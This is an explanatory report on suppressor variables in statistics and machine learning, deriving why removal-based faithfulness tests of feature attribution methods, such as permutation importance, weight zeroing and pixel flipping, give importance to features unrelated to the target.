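# Suppressor features and the faithfulness of feature attribution methods

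## What is a suppressor, and what does a faithfulness test measure?

A suppressor is an input feature that carries no information about the quantity a model predicts but still improves the predictions, because it helps the model cancel noise in another feature. Researchers in psychological testing described the effect around 1940. It became a problem for artificial intelligence much later, when people began to score the importance of each input to explain a trained model's answers. Suppressors often get high scores, and the usual tests of whether such scores are right do not catch the problem because suppressors also do well on those tests.

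### The smallest case

Two features are enough to show the effect. Let z be a class label that comes up −1 or +1 with equal chance, and let the target, meaning the quantity the model learns to predict, be that label. One instrument measures the label, but an unrelated disturbance η leaks into its reading. Another instrument picks up the disturbance and nothing else:

> x1 = z + η,  x2 = η,  y = z

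The example goes back to a brain-imaging paper by Stefan Haufe and colleagues, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses it in this form.

A model with access to x2 alone can only guess. The disturbance has the same distribution whichever label came up, so no value of x2 makes either label more likely. A model with access to x1 alone does better, but not perfectly. If η is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule is to go by the sign of x1, and that rule is right about 84% of the time. It fails when the noise is large enough to push the reading across zero. A model with both features can subtract:

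> x1 − x2 = z + η − η = z = y

Adding x2, which has no predictive value by itself, raises accuracy from 84% to 100%. Here x1 is the informative feature, η is the distractor, and x2 is the suppressor.

The weights in this rule are 1 and −1, so anyone who judges importance by the size of the weights will conclude that the two features matter equally. Suppose the second instrument records only a tenth of the disturbance, x2 = η/10. The rule that recovers the label is then x1 − 10·x2, and the suppressor has ten times the weight of the feature that contains the label. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) work out the general linear case in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* and find that the ratio of the two weights depends only on how strongly each feature records the distractor.

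Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is associated with a change in blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Healthy blood pressure, however, depends on age. To use invented numbers, suppose the healthy baseline is 115 at age 30 and 135 at age 70, and the disease adds 15. A reading of 131 is then suspicious at age 30 but unremarkable at age 70. Age is a suppressor here because it gives a doctor no hint about who is ill on its own, but helps the doctor interpret blood pressure.

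### Horst and after

Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*, trace the idea to Mendershausen, who in 1939 described "clearing variates" that were unrelated to the outcome but related to other predictors. The present name comes from Horst, who in 1941 distinguished "prediction variables", which correlate appreciably with the outcome, from "suppression variables", which hardly correlate with the outcome but correlate substantially with the predictors. He explained that most predictors have a part that is relevant to the outcome and a part that isn't, and that a suppression variable removes some of the irrelevant part.

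The algebra of ordinary regression makes this less mysterious. Take two predictors and an outcome, all standardized, and write r for the correlations between them. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* gives the usual formula for the weight on the second predictor:

> β2 = (r_y2 − r_y1 · r_12) / (1 − r_12²)

For a variable of Horst's kind, r_y2 is zero but the product r_y1 · r_12 remains, so the variable's weight is zero only if the other predictor is uncorrelated with the target or the two predictors are uncorrelated with each other. Adding the variable raises the share of variance that the regression explains from r_y1² to r_y1² / (1 − r_12²). In the two-feature example with a noise standard deviation of 1, both squared correlations equal one half, so the explained share rises from one half to one.

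Later writers used the word "suppressor" with different definitions. Friedman and Wall (2005), in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, present Horst's definition (no correlation with the outcome, some correlation with the other predictor, more variance explained) alongside one that Darlington gave in 1968. For Darlington, a suppressor is a variable that gets a negative regression weight although no predictor correlates negatively with the outcome. Reversing a variable's sign can make the two definitions disagree. If the disturbance is recorded with the opposite sign, x2 = −η, the perfect rule becomes x1 + x2. Horst's conditions still hold, but Darlington's fails because x2 no longer has a negative weight.

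In 1974, Conger defined a suppressor as a variable whose presence increases the regression weights of other variables. Pandey and Elliott quote Conger's remark that "a suppressor is not defined by its own regression weight". This definition includes variables that correlate with the outcome. For example, Conger described pairs in which each predictor correlates positively with the outcome and negatively with its partner, so that each removes noise from the other.

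Friedman and Wall tried to fit all of this into one scheme. They held the two predictors' correlations with the outcome fixed, varied the correlation between the predictors, and divided the results into regions. As Nazifi and Fadishei (2022) explain in *Supsim*, "enhancement" covers the cases where the two predictors together explain more than the sum of what each explains alone, and "suppression" is a separate region. Horst's original case, with r_y2 at zero, falls under enhancement. The most systematic classification of suppression therefore places the classical suppressor outside the region called "suppression", which gives some idea of how loose the vocabulary is.

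From here on, this report uses a definition close to Horst's. A suppressor is a feature that is statistically independent of the target but improves prediction by helping the model remove noise from another feature. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, which rules out only a linear relation. A neural network can also exploit nonlinear relations.

### Colliders and confounders

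None of these definitions explains how a feature can be independent of the target and still help to predict it. Causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect, do that better. The two-feature example looks like this:

> Y → X1 ← X2

The label and the disturbance both affect x1, which makes x1 a collider. The two causes are independent of each other, but they become dependent once the value of x1 is fixed, because each possible label then requires a different disturbance. If x1 = 0.5, for example, either the label is +1 and the disturbance is −0.5, or the label is −1 and the disturbance is 1.5, so knowing x2 is enough to identify the label. A model with both inputs makes each prediction from a particular value of x1, so this dependence applies to every prediction it makes.

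Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, build a medical case with the same structure. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, against the doctor's orders. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate. Now compare two patients who both score 130:

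- One had a carbohydrate intake of 20. Breakfast accounts for a reading of about 93, the rest needs explaining, and Bayes' rule puts the chance of diabetes above 99%.
- The other had an intake of 100. Breakfast accounts for a reading of 125 with no help from any disease, and the chance of diabetes is below 0.1%.

In the model, a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes. This is correct given the glucose reading, but it does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Statisticians call an association that arises this way collider bias.

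Martin and Haufe use this mechanism to define suppressors more broadly, because they find that older definitions partly contradict each other or make sense only for linear models. They count any feature as a suppressor if a path containing a collider joins it to the target. On this definition, a suppressor may itself be informative. If age did raise the risk of the disease in the blood pressure example, it would be connected to the target both directly and through the collider, blood pressure. Age would then still be a suppressor under Martin and Haufe's definition, but not under the narrower one.

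In the two-feature example, the target causes the informative feature, as a disease causes a symptom. In Horst's examples the order in time was reversed, with aptitudes coming before the performance they predicted. Pilots' verbal ability barely correlated with their navigational skill, but adding it to a measure of technical ability greatly improved predictions of that skill. *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables* (Kim, 2019) asks which causal diagrams could produce this pattern. If technical ability directly caused navigational skill, verbal ability should correlate with navigational skill too, because it correlates with technical ability. It barely does, so Kim infers that technical ability and navigational skill share a hidden common cause. Technical ability, the informative feature, is then again a collider, between verbal ability (the suppressor) and the hidden cause.

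Kim also noticed that economists and epidemiologists call a variable in the suppressor's position an instrumental variable. Researchers in causal inference have recently advised against including one in a regression as an ordinary predictor, while psychologists have long advised including suppressors. Kim explains the conflict by a difference in purpose, since the psychologists want to predict an outcome and the causal researchers want to explain what causes it. Much of the later argument about importance scores also comes from people wanting different things from them.

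A confounder is easy to mistake for a suppressor, but its arrows run differently:

> X1 ← X2 → Y

A confounder x2 is a common cause of x1 and the target, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Wilming and colleagues, in *Theoretical Behavior*, give the example of watermarks in image collections. A model may learn to classify by the watermark and then do badly on images without one. The simplest way to tell a confounder from a suppressor is to try predicting the target from x2 alone, which works to some degree only if x2 is a confounder. An importance score alone does not show which of the two it has picked out, and the difference matters to someone deciding what to do about the model. If a hospital's model relies on a confounder, it may do badly on another hospital's data. If the feature is a suppressor, the model may only be using it to correct for a baseline.

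### Scores and the tests of scores

Feature attribution methods give each input feature a score for its importance. A global method gives one set of scores for the whole model, while a local method gives a separate set for each input. Haufe and colleagues use the example of a neural network that predicts death in intensive care. For this network, a global method gives age a single score, while a local method gives age a separate score for each patient.

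The correct values of such scores are unknown for ordinary data, so researchers instead ask whether an attribution is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does. Faithfulness is hard to define precisely. Wilming and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) for the observation that it has numerous versions, some tied to particular attribution methods. In the most widely adopted version, removing a feature that matters should make the model perform worse.

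The simplest way to remove a feature from a linear model is weight zeroing, which sets the feature's weight to zero and takes the rise in error as its importance. Permutation feature importance uses the same score but leaves the model unchanged and shuffles the feature's values across the examples. For instance, each patient might keep their own blood pressure but get another patient's age. Pixel flipping tests an existing attribution by removing features in the order it ranks them, most important first, and recording how fast the model's output or accuracy falls. A steep fall counts as evidence for the attribution.

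Weight zeroing and permutation assign scores to features, while pixel flipping evaluates a set of scores, but the two tasks are similar. Wilming and colleagues note that faithfulness metrics are themselves attribution methods, because they are algorithms that turn a removal into a number. If removal gives a suppressor credit, a test based on removal will give a good score to any attribution that also credits the suppressor.

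Setting the weight on x2 to zero in the rule x1 − x2 leaves the noise in x1, and shuffling x2 makes the model subtract the wrong noise. Both changes reduce accuracy, so removal gives x2 a positive score.

It is less clear what this implies about the intact model. In the data, both features contain the disturbance, so raising η by one raises x1 and x2 by one and leaves the output unchanged. Over the whole dataset, the output is statistically independent of x2. Haufe and colleagues make this point about a near-identical example, and they doubt that a model "using a feature" has a clear meaning there. A removal test works by altering x2 while leaving the copy of η inside x1 untouched, so it measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the two varying together.

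### A standard stated in terms of the data

There are, then, two sets of features that the word "important" might pick out. *Scrutinizing XAI* keeps them apart: the features that influence the model's decision, and the features that have a statistical relation to the target. In the two-feature example x1 and x2 both belong to the set that influences the model, and only x1 belongs to the set related to the target. Wilming and colleagues argue there that an attribution method should highlight nothing outside the set related to the target. That requirement has since acquired a name, the statistical association property, or SAP. For a feature X_j and a target Y it reads:

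> X_j scored as important ⇒ X_j is not independent of Y

x_j and y are dependent when p(x_j, y) differs from p(x_j) · p(y) for at least some values. Haufe and colleagues add that the score's difference from zero should be statistically significant, since estimates from finite data are rarely exactly zero.

The SAP is a one-way implication, so a method that scored every feature at zero would satisfy it. The formula also doesn't refer to the model, which is odd for a standard that applies to explanations of models. A method that highlighted an informative feature the model ignores would therefore satisfy it too. For these reasons, the SAP's proponents call it a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. Whether it is the right standard is disputed. Even Martin and Haufe, who want scores free of collider bias, hold that judging features one at a time misses those that matter only in combination.

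Removal tests are not disputed in the same way, because they clearly measure whether the model does worse without a feature. But people usually want to know something else, such as whether a brain region is related to a disease or whether sex is related to who falls ill. To answer such questions with a removal test, we must also know whether a fall in accuracy shows that the feature carries information about the target.

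## How much importance do weight zeroing, pixel flipping and permutation give a suppressor?

Weight zeroing and permutation give a suppressor a positive score whenever its noise correlates with the noise in the informative feature. Wilming and colleagues prove this in *Theoretical Behavior* by deriving exact scores for a version of the two-feature example, and they extend the result to pixel flipping by treating weight zeroing as its simplest form. In the numerical case below, the suppressor gets about a quarter of the informative feature's score, although on its own it predicts the target no better than chance. With more features, a suppressor can outscore every informative feature in the model.

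### Two features with correlated noise

In the simplest version of the example, x2 was an exact copy of the disturbance in x1. Two real instruments would rarely agree that well, so Wilming and colleagues give each feature its own noise and let the two noises correlate:

> x1 = z + η1,  x2 = η2,  y = z

As before, the label z is −1 or +1 with equal chance. The noise terms are Gaussian with mean zero, variances s1² and s2², and correlation c. The feature x2 is independent of the label for every c. Setting c = 1 and s1 = s2 gives the earlier example. With c = 0, x2 is noise that doesn't help any model predict the label.

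The best rule follows from a small regression. Someone who knows x2 can guess the noise in x1, and the best guess is (c·s1/s2)·x2. Subtracting it gives

> x1 − (c·s1/s2)·x2 = z + remaining noise

The remaining noise has variance s1²(1 − c²), compared with s1² before the correction. Classifying by the sign of this expression is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other rule based on x1 and x2 makes fewer errors. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves the sign alone, so Wilming and colleagues are free to choose the scale, and they make the squared weights add up to one:

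> w1 = α,  w2 = −α·c·s1/s2,  with α = (1 + (c·s1/s2)²)^(−1/2)

This choice of scale has no effect on accuracy. It does affect squared error, which matters later.

### From pixel flipping to weight zeroing

Pixel flipping began with black-and-white images of handwritten digits. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach and colleagues (2015) scored each pixel's relevance to a prediction, flipped pixels in order of score, and measured how the prediction changed. They also flipped the pixels that counted most strongly against a wrong answer, and partway through, the classifier mistook 3s for 8s.

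Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. Their version handles one image at a time:

1. Rank small regions of the image, nine pixels by nine, from most to least relevant according to the attribution.
2. Replace the top region with random values and record the network's score for the class it originally predicted.
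3. Replace the next region too, leaving the earlier one scrambled, and record the score again.
4. Continue for 100 regions, which make up 15.7% of the image.

The attribution's mark is the average drop in the score over all steps and 5,040 images, and a larger drop is better. The test is still in use. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes a version that measures the area under the curve, so a smaller number is better.

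For a linear model, weight zeroing and pixel flipping perform the same basic operation. Replacing the input xj with zero removes exactly wj·xj from the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to show that several attribution methods agree on linear models. Setting the weight wj to zero removes the same term. Zero is also a natural replacement value here because both features average zero. This is why Wilming and colleagues call weight zeroing the simplest form of flipping a feature.

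The simplification omits three differences, though. The image procedure removes regions cumulatively, so the effect of the tenth removal depends on the nine before it, whereas weight zeroing restores each feature before removing the next. Each image also has its own ranking of regions, while weight zeroing gives each feature one score for the whole population. Finally, Samek and colleagues record the network's output without using the correct labels, while Wilming and colleagues record the rise in squared error against the label. The last two differences matter a lot for a suppressor.

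### Deriving the scores

The model's output is f = w1·x1 + w2·x2. Substituting the definitions of the features gives its error on one example:

> y − f = (1 − w1)·z − w1·η1 − w2·η2

Now square this and average over the population. The label always squares to 1 and is independent of the noise, so every product of label and noise averages to zero. What remains is

> squared error = (1 − w1)² + w1²s1² + w2²s2² + 2·w1·w2·c·s1·s2

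The last term is the one that makes a suppressor useful. Because w2 has the opposite sign to c, the term is negative and reduces the error. Inserting the optimal weights turns w2²s2² into α²c²s1² and the last term into −2α²c²s1². It helps to write A for the quantity α²c²s1², which is the variance of the correction w2·x2. The intact model's error is then

> both features: (1 − α)² + α²s1² − A

Setting a weight to zero deletes every term that contains it:

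> w2 = 0: (1 − α)² + α²s1²
> w1 = 0: 1 + A

Shuffling is slightly different. A shuffled x2 keeps its variance s2² but no longer has anything to do with x1, so the term w2²s2² stays and the useful last term disappears. A shuffled x1 keeps its variance too, which is 1 + s1² because x1 contains the label as well as noise, but it loses its relation to both y and x2:

> shuffling x2: (1 − α)² + α²s1² + A
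> shuffling x1: 1 + α²(1 + s1²) + A

Each importance score is one of these four errors minus the error of the intact model:

| Feature | Weight zeroing | Permutation |
|---|---|---|
| x1 (informative) | 2α − α² + α²s1²(2c² − 1) | 2α + 2α²c²s1² |
| x2 (suppressor) | α²c²s1² | 2α²c²s1² |

These are the scores that Wilming and colleagues publish. One line of their appendix drops the minus sign from w2, but their results are correct. Both of the suppressor's scores contain c², so they are zero when the noises are uncorrelated and positive otherwise. Removal tests therefore give no importance to a feature that is pure noise, provided the model doesn't use it.

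### A worked case

If s1² = 0.8, s2² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, then (c·s1/s2)² is 1.024 and α is about 0.703. The weights are about 0.703 and −0.711, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude.

| Change to the model or data | Squared error | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | | 96.9% |
| w2 = 0 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 86.8% |
| Shuffling x2 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 80.9% |
| w1 = 0 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 50% |
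| Shuffling x1 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 50% |

The accuracies in the top three rows depend on how much noise is added to the label. Divided by α, the output is the label plus Gaussian noise, and the model is wrong when the noise gives the sum the opposite sign from the label. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.54 when the model uses both features, 0.89 when x2 is removed, and 1.15 when x2 is shuffled.

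The removal scores of 0.25 and 0.51 come from the ten percentage points of accuracy that the correction adds and, for shuffling, from some extra damage. They don't reflect any information about the label in x2 by itself, since a model trained on x2 alone would be right 50% of the time.

### Why shuffling doubles the suppressor's score

The model is less accurate with x2 shuffled (80.9%) than without x2 (86.8%). Zeroing the weight only removes the noise correction, which raises the squared error by A. Shuffling removes the same correction and also adds another example's noise, which has variance A, so the squared error rises by 2A.

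The same extra error arises for any feature in a linear model, since shuffling always adds the variance of the term wj·xj. For x1 that variance is 0.89, which is the whole gap between the zeroing score of 1.02 and the permutation score of 1.91. The permutation score is less than double the zeroing score only because of how Wilming and colleagues scale the weights. With the scale that minimises squared error, the weights become 0.776 and −0.786, and permutation gives exactly twice the zeroing score for both features (2.17 against 1.09 for x1, and 0.62 against 0.31 for x2).

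This doubling is a known property of permutation importance. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves that when the true regression function is a sum of one term per feature, a feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of its term. This holds whether or not the feature correlates with the target. A suppressor's term has variance, so the suppressor gets a positive score too.

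The score may be an artefact of unrealistic data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object to permutation importance mainly because shuffling creates combinations that never occur in practice. Their example is a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women, and the model has to extrapolate because it had no such cases in its training data. In their simulations with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same true effect.

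Linear models did not show that error. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation score is twice the squared weight times the feature's sum of squares, regardless of how the features correlate. A linear model applies the same weights to unusual combinations of feature values, so the suppressor's 0.51 is not an extrapolation error. A flexible model that extrapolates badly could add such an error to the score.

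A formula from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, helps to locate where the score does come from. It applies to any linear model, whether or not the weights are optimal. Rewritten as a difference in squared error, it reads

> permutation score of xj = 2·wj·[Cov(y, xj) − sum over the other features k of wk·Cov(xk, xj)]

Part of a feature's score comes from its covariance with the target, and the rest comes from its covariances with the other features. In the worked case, x1 gets 1.406 from the target and 0.506 from x2, while x2 gets nothing from the target and 0.506 from x1. Both get 0.506 because shuffling either feature breaks their relation to each other. A reader can't recover the two parts of a score from the total alone.

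Haufe and colleagues point out that the same pair of weights that cancels noise here would mean something completely different if the features were independent, because the model would then be adding up separate pieces of evidence about the target. So neither the weights nor a removal score can show what a feature contributes without some knowledge of how the features vary together.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, however, call their measure "model reliance" and did not intend it to detect associations with the target. They usually express it as the error after scrambling a feature divided by the original error, and they describe a model with a ratio of 2 as relying heavily on the feature. The suppressor's ratio in the worked case is about 3.2. That seems to be a correct description of how much the model's accuracy depends on having the right x2 for each example.

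A positive score does not imply that a feature is associated with the target. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves this with a feature whose score is positive only because shuffling breaks its dependence on another feature. The guide also states that the inference would be valid if the features were independent of each other given the target. In the two-feature model, x1 and x2 have correlation c within each class, so this condition fails whenever x2 is a suppressor.

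Even if the features are independent overall, a nonzero permutation score doesn't show that a feature is associated with the target on its own. Suppose the features are two independent fair coin tosses and the target is whether they match. Neither toss alone gives any information about the target, but shuffling either one cuts a perfect model's accuracy to 50%. A score of zero doesn't rule out an association either, because a badly fitted model may have missed an informative feature.

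### What if the test records the output?

Wilming and colleagues conclude from the squared-error scores that pixel flipping assigns importance to suppressors. Whether it does so in the linear model depends on what the test records.

Suppose we record the raw output f as support for the class the model originally picked, and average it over many examples. Removing x2 changes the output by w2·x2, which lowers the support in some examples and raises it in others. As in the simpler example, the intact output is statistically independent of x2, so these changes cancel exactly and removing the suppressor produces an average drop of zero. Removing x1 first reduces the average support to zero. This version of the test would assign all of the importance to the informative feature.

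The result changes if we measure something that depends on the spread of the outputs, such as accuracy or probability. Without x2, the outputs have the same average support but vary more, so more of them have the wrong sign and accuracy falls. If we convert the output into a calibrated probability, removing x2 lowers the average probability of the correct class from about 95% to about 86%. Most examples start with a probability close to 1, so a change in the output can lower it much more than raise it.

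So the finding about pixel flipping holds in this model for versions that record accuracy, loss or class probability, but not for a version that averages the raw linear score. Deep networks are not linear, and their raw scores may well respond to a suppressor's removal, but the two-feature calculation alone can't establish that.

### Does it help to look only at the ranking?

One could defend removal tests by arguing that small positive scores do little harm, because people mostly look at the top of the list, and in the worked case x1 is there with four times the score of x2. Wilming and colleagues reply that ranking does not generally fix the problem, but their supporting example uses raw weights rather than removal scores. With c = −0.8, s1² = 1 and s2² = 0.15, the optimal weights are about 0.44 for x1 and 0.90 for x2 (the paper prints 0.42 for x1). Anyone who ranks by weight would put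 the suppressor, x2, first and might think it twice as important as x1.

Removal tests do much better on the same data. Zeroing scores x1 at 0.73 and x2 at 0.12, and permutation scores them at 1.11 and 0.24. The suppressor's weight is large mainly because x2 has a small spread, as with the earlier instrument that recorded only a tenth of the disturbance. Removal tests depend on the product w2·x2, which stays the same whatever the units of x2.

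In the two-feature model, permutation in fact always ranks the features correctly. Subtracting the suppressor's score from the informative feature's score leaves 2α, which is positive for any choice of variances and correlation. For weight zeroing, the corresponding difference simplifies to

> score of x1 − score of x2 = 1 − (squared error of the intact model)

The informative feature therefore comes first as long as the model's squared error is below 1, which is the error of a model that always outputs zero. The error can exceed 1 when the data are very noisy. With s1² = s2² = 4 and c = 0.3, the squared error is 3.34, and zeroing gives x1 a score of −2.01 and x2 a score of 0.33. Accuracy still ranks x1 first, since removing x1 cuts accuracy from 70% to 50%, while removing x2 lowers it by less than one percentage point. Zeroing reverses the order because the scaling of the weights makes the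 outputs far too large for labels of −1 and +1. With weights that minimise squared error, the error is always below 1, so the informative feature comes first.

If two features were all that mattered, then, ranking would be a decent defence. It breaks down when several informative features share the work and a single suppressor serves them all. Here is an invented example, made up for illustration and not taken from the literature. Four instruments measure the same label, and the same disturbance η leaks into all of them. Each also has its own private noise εi. A fifth instrument records the disturbance alone:

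> xi = z + η + εi for i = 1 to 4,  x5 = η

All the noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The best rule averages the four readings and subtracts the disturbance, which leaves the label plus averaged private noise of variance 1/4. This rule is right 97.7% of the time.

| Feature removed | Accuracy after zeroing | Zeroing score | Accuracy after shuffling | Permutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
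| One informative feature | 93.3% | 0.06 | 87.1% | 0.25 |
| The suppressor | 81.4% | 1.00 | 74.8% | 2.00 |

The suppressor ranks first in every column by a wide margin. Its permutation score is eight times that of any informative feature, and its zeroing score is sixteen times as high. A researcher who kept only the top-ranked feature would keep the suppressor, x5, which alone gives 50% accuracy, and discard four features that each give about 76% alone.

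The informative features score low because they can substitute for one another. When one is missing, three others still carry information about the label, but nothing else in the data can replace the suppressor. Gregorutti and colleagues show that when features are equally correlated with the target and equally correlated with each other, each one's permutation importance shrinks as the group grows. If the correlation with the target is 0.7 and the correlation between features is 0.5, importance falls from 0.44 with two features to 0.03 with ten, even though each feature is as informative as before. A suppressor with no substitutes keeps its full score, so it rises in the ranking as the other scores fall.

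Cumulative removal, as in the original pixel-flipping procedure, might seem to solve this, because it eventually removes all the substitutes. The table gives the accuracy of the five-feature model as we zero one weight after another, in two different orders:

| Number of features removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor first, then the informative features | 81.4% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 76.0% | 50% |
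| Informative features first, then the suppressor | 93.3% | 79.3% | 62.4% | 50% | 50% |

Which removal order looks more faithful depends on when the test stops. Over the first one or two removals, average accuracy is lower when the suppressor is removed first, so an attribution that ranks the suppressor at the top scores better. Once the average covers three or more removals, an attribution that ranks the informative features first scores better. Samek and colleagues stopped after removing 15.7% of each image, which is less than the 20% of features that a single removal takes out in this example.

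Much of the steep fall in the second row comes from the model's fixed weights rather than from lost information. With three informative features gone, a rule using the remaining one and the suppressor could still reach 84% accuracy. The model reaches only 62.4% because it still subtracts the whole disturbance, while the remaining informative feature, whose weight is still one quarter, adds only a quarter of it. A model retrained on those two features would subtract the right amount.

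## Can a better way of removing features solve the problem?

Better removal methods do not stop removal tests from crediting suppressors, and some can increase that credit. They address a separate fault, which is that removal tests often give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. Researchers have made progress on this fault by retraining models, choosing better replacement values and sampling from conditional distributions.

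### Unrealistic inputs

Hooker and Mentch use another simulation to show how extrapolation inflates a score. The target is x1 plus a little noise, and x2 has no effect on it but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They train random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 such points. The points lie along a diagonal, so the corner where x1 is large and x2 is small is almost empty. Shuffling x2 moves many test points into that corner. Some trees then predict from training points that resemble the test point in x2 but not in x1, so the forest appears to depend on x2. With neural networks, the inflation comes instead from predictions in the nearly empty corners, which vary widely from one trained network to the next.

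In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained the same architecture from scratch on the altered photographs, it reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from lost information.

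### Retraining and imputation

Their remedy is a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training images, and measure its accuracy on the modified test images.

Hooker and colleagues repeat the training five times for each attribution method and each share of removed pixels. A steep fall in accuracy is evidence in favour of the method. On three large image datasets, the basic gradient methods they tried did no better than a random ranking. ROAR takes extra computing time, and it measures a new network instead of the one whose predictions the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation.

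Retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so the test removes it. This leaves a hole where the object was, and a retrained network can classify the image by the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good attribution scores badly.

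They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the image after filling, then

> I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third can offset the second, but it is zero if the mask can be recovered exactly from the image, as when all the removed pixels have one reserved colour.

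Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), therefore hides which pixels were removed. It fills each missing pixel from its neighbours by linear interpolation and adds a little noise. This let them skip retraining without much change in the results, which reduced computation by up to 99%. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are biased by how blurry an attribution map is.

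Inpainting uses a generative model to replace the removed pixels with plausible content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses it because deleting, blurring or averaging pixels can push an image out of distribution and produce predictions that have little to do with the removed content.

For tabular data, the counterpart is conditional permutation or resampling. To remove pregnancy status from a patient's record, a researcher draws a new value from patients of the same sex whose other values are similar, so no man is recorded as pregnant. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conditional version of model reliance, the permutation measure that coauthor Cynthia Rudin helped introduce. It also proposes using knockoffs, synthetic features that imitate the real ones'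 correlations without adding information about the target.

### Forty ways to remove a patch

The choice of replacement for removed features can determine which attribution method ranks highest. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) built 40 occlusion strategies by combining five ways of filling a gap (ranging from the mean colour to inpainting with a diffusion model), four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. They ranked the same attribution methods under each strategy on 100 ImageNet photographs, once removing the most influential patches first and once the least influential first. When the least influential patches go first, a good attribution should keep the prediction intact for as long as possible.

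The 40 strategies produced 17 different rankings when the most influential patches were removed first and 23 when the least influential were removed first. When the most influential patches were removed first and replaced with patches copied from other training photographs, integrated gradients ranked above two other well-known methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and saliency, but with diffusion inpainting it ranked below both. Reversing the removal order also reversed that result. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone promoting a method could choose the set-up in which it ranks first.

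To compare the strategies, they remove random patches and track the probability the model gives to its original class. A slow decline means the model can still use what remains of the image. Diffusion inpainting did best on this measure. Patches from other photographs look natural but did badly because they don't fit the rest of the image. Under the least reliable strategies, a random ranking beat established attribution methods.

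The random curve also explains much of the disagreement. If the prediction collapses whatever one removes, there is little room for a good attribution to make it collapse faster, but plenty of room for one to preserve it. If random removal does little damage, the reverse holds. Blücher and colleagues combine the two orders into a symmetric relevance gain:

> gain = (area under the curve, least influential first) − (area under the curve, most influential first)

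The random baseline cancels in the subtraction. This cut the number of rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods near the bottom. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance of the mark across set-ups fell from 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the one-sided measures to 0.0005. The combined measure makes the results depend much less on the filling. But consistency alone doesn't show that a high-ranked feature has anything to do with the target.

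### What recent evaluations use

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 mix old and new tests. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) compare 15 attribution methods on nine metrics, including deletion (the same idea as pixel flipping) and insertion, which adds pixels back in ranked order. They fill removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour and say this is common practice and avoids out-of-distribution artefacts. That claim is hard to reconcile with ROAR's results, in which filling with a constant reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.5%.

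Other papers use several tests to avoid relying on any single one. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports deletion, insertion, the difference between them, ROAR, ROAD and whether the attribution falls on the labelled object. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses both removal orders and averages its results over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses pixel flipping with the mean, and measures the area over the first 5% and 20% of the curve.

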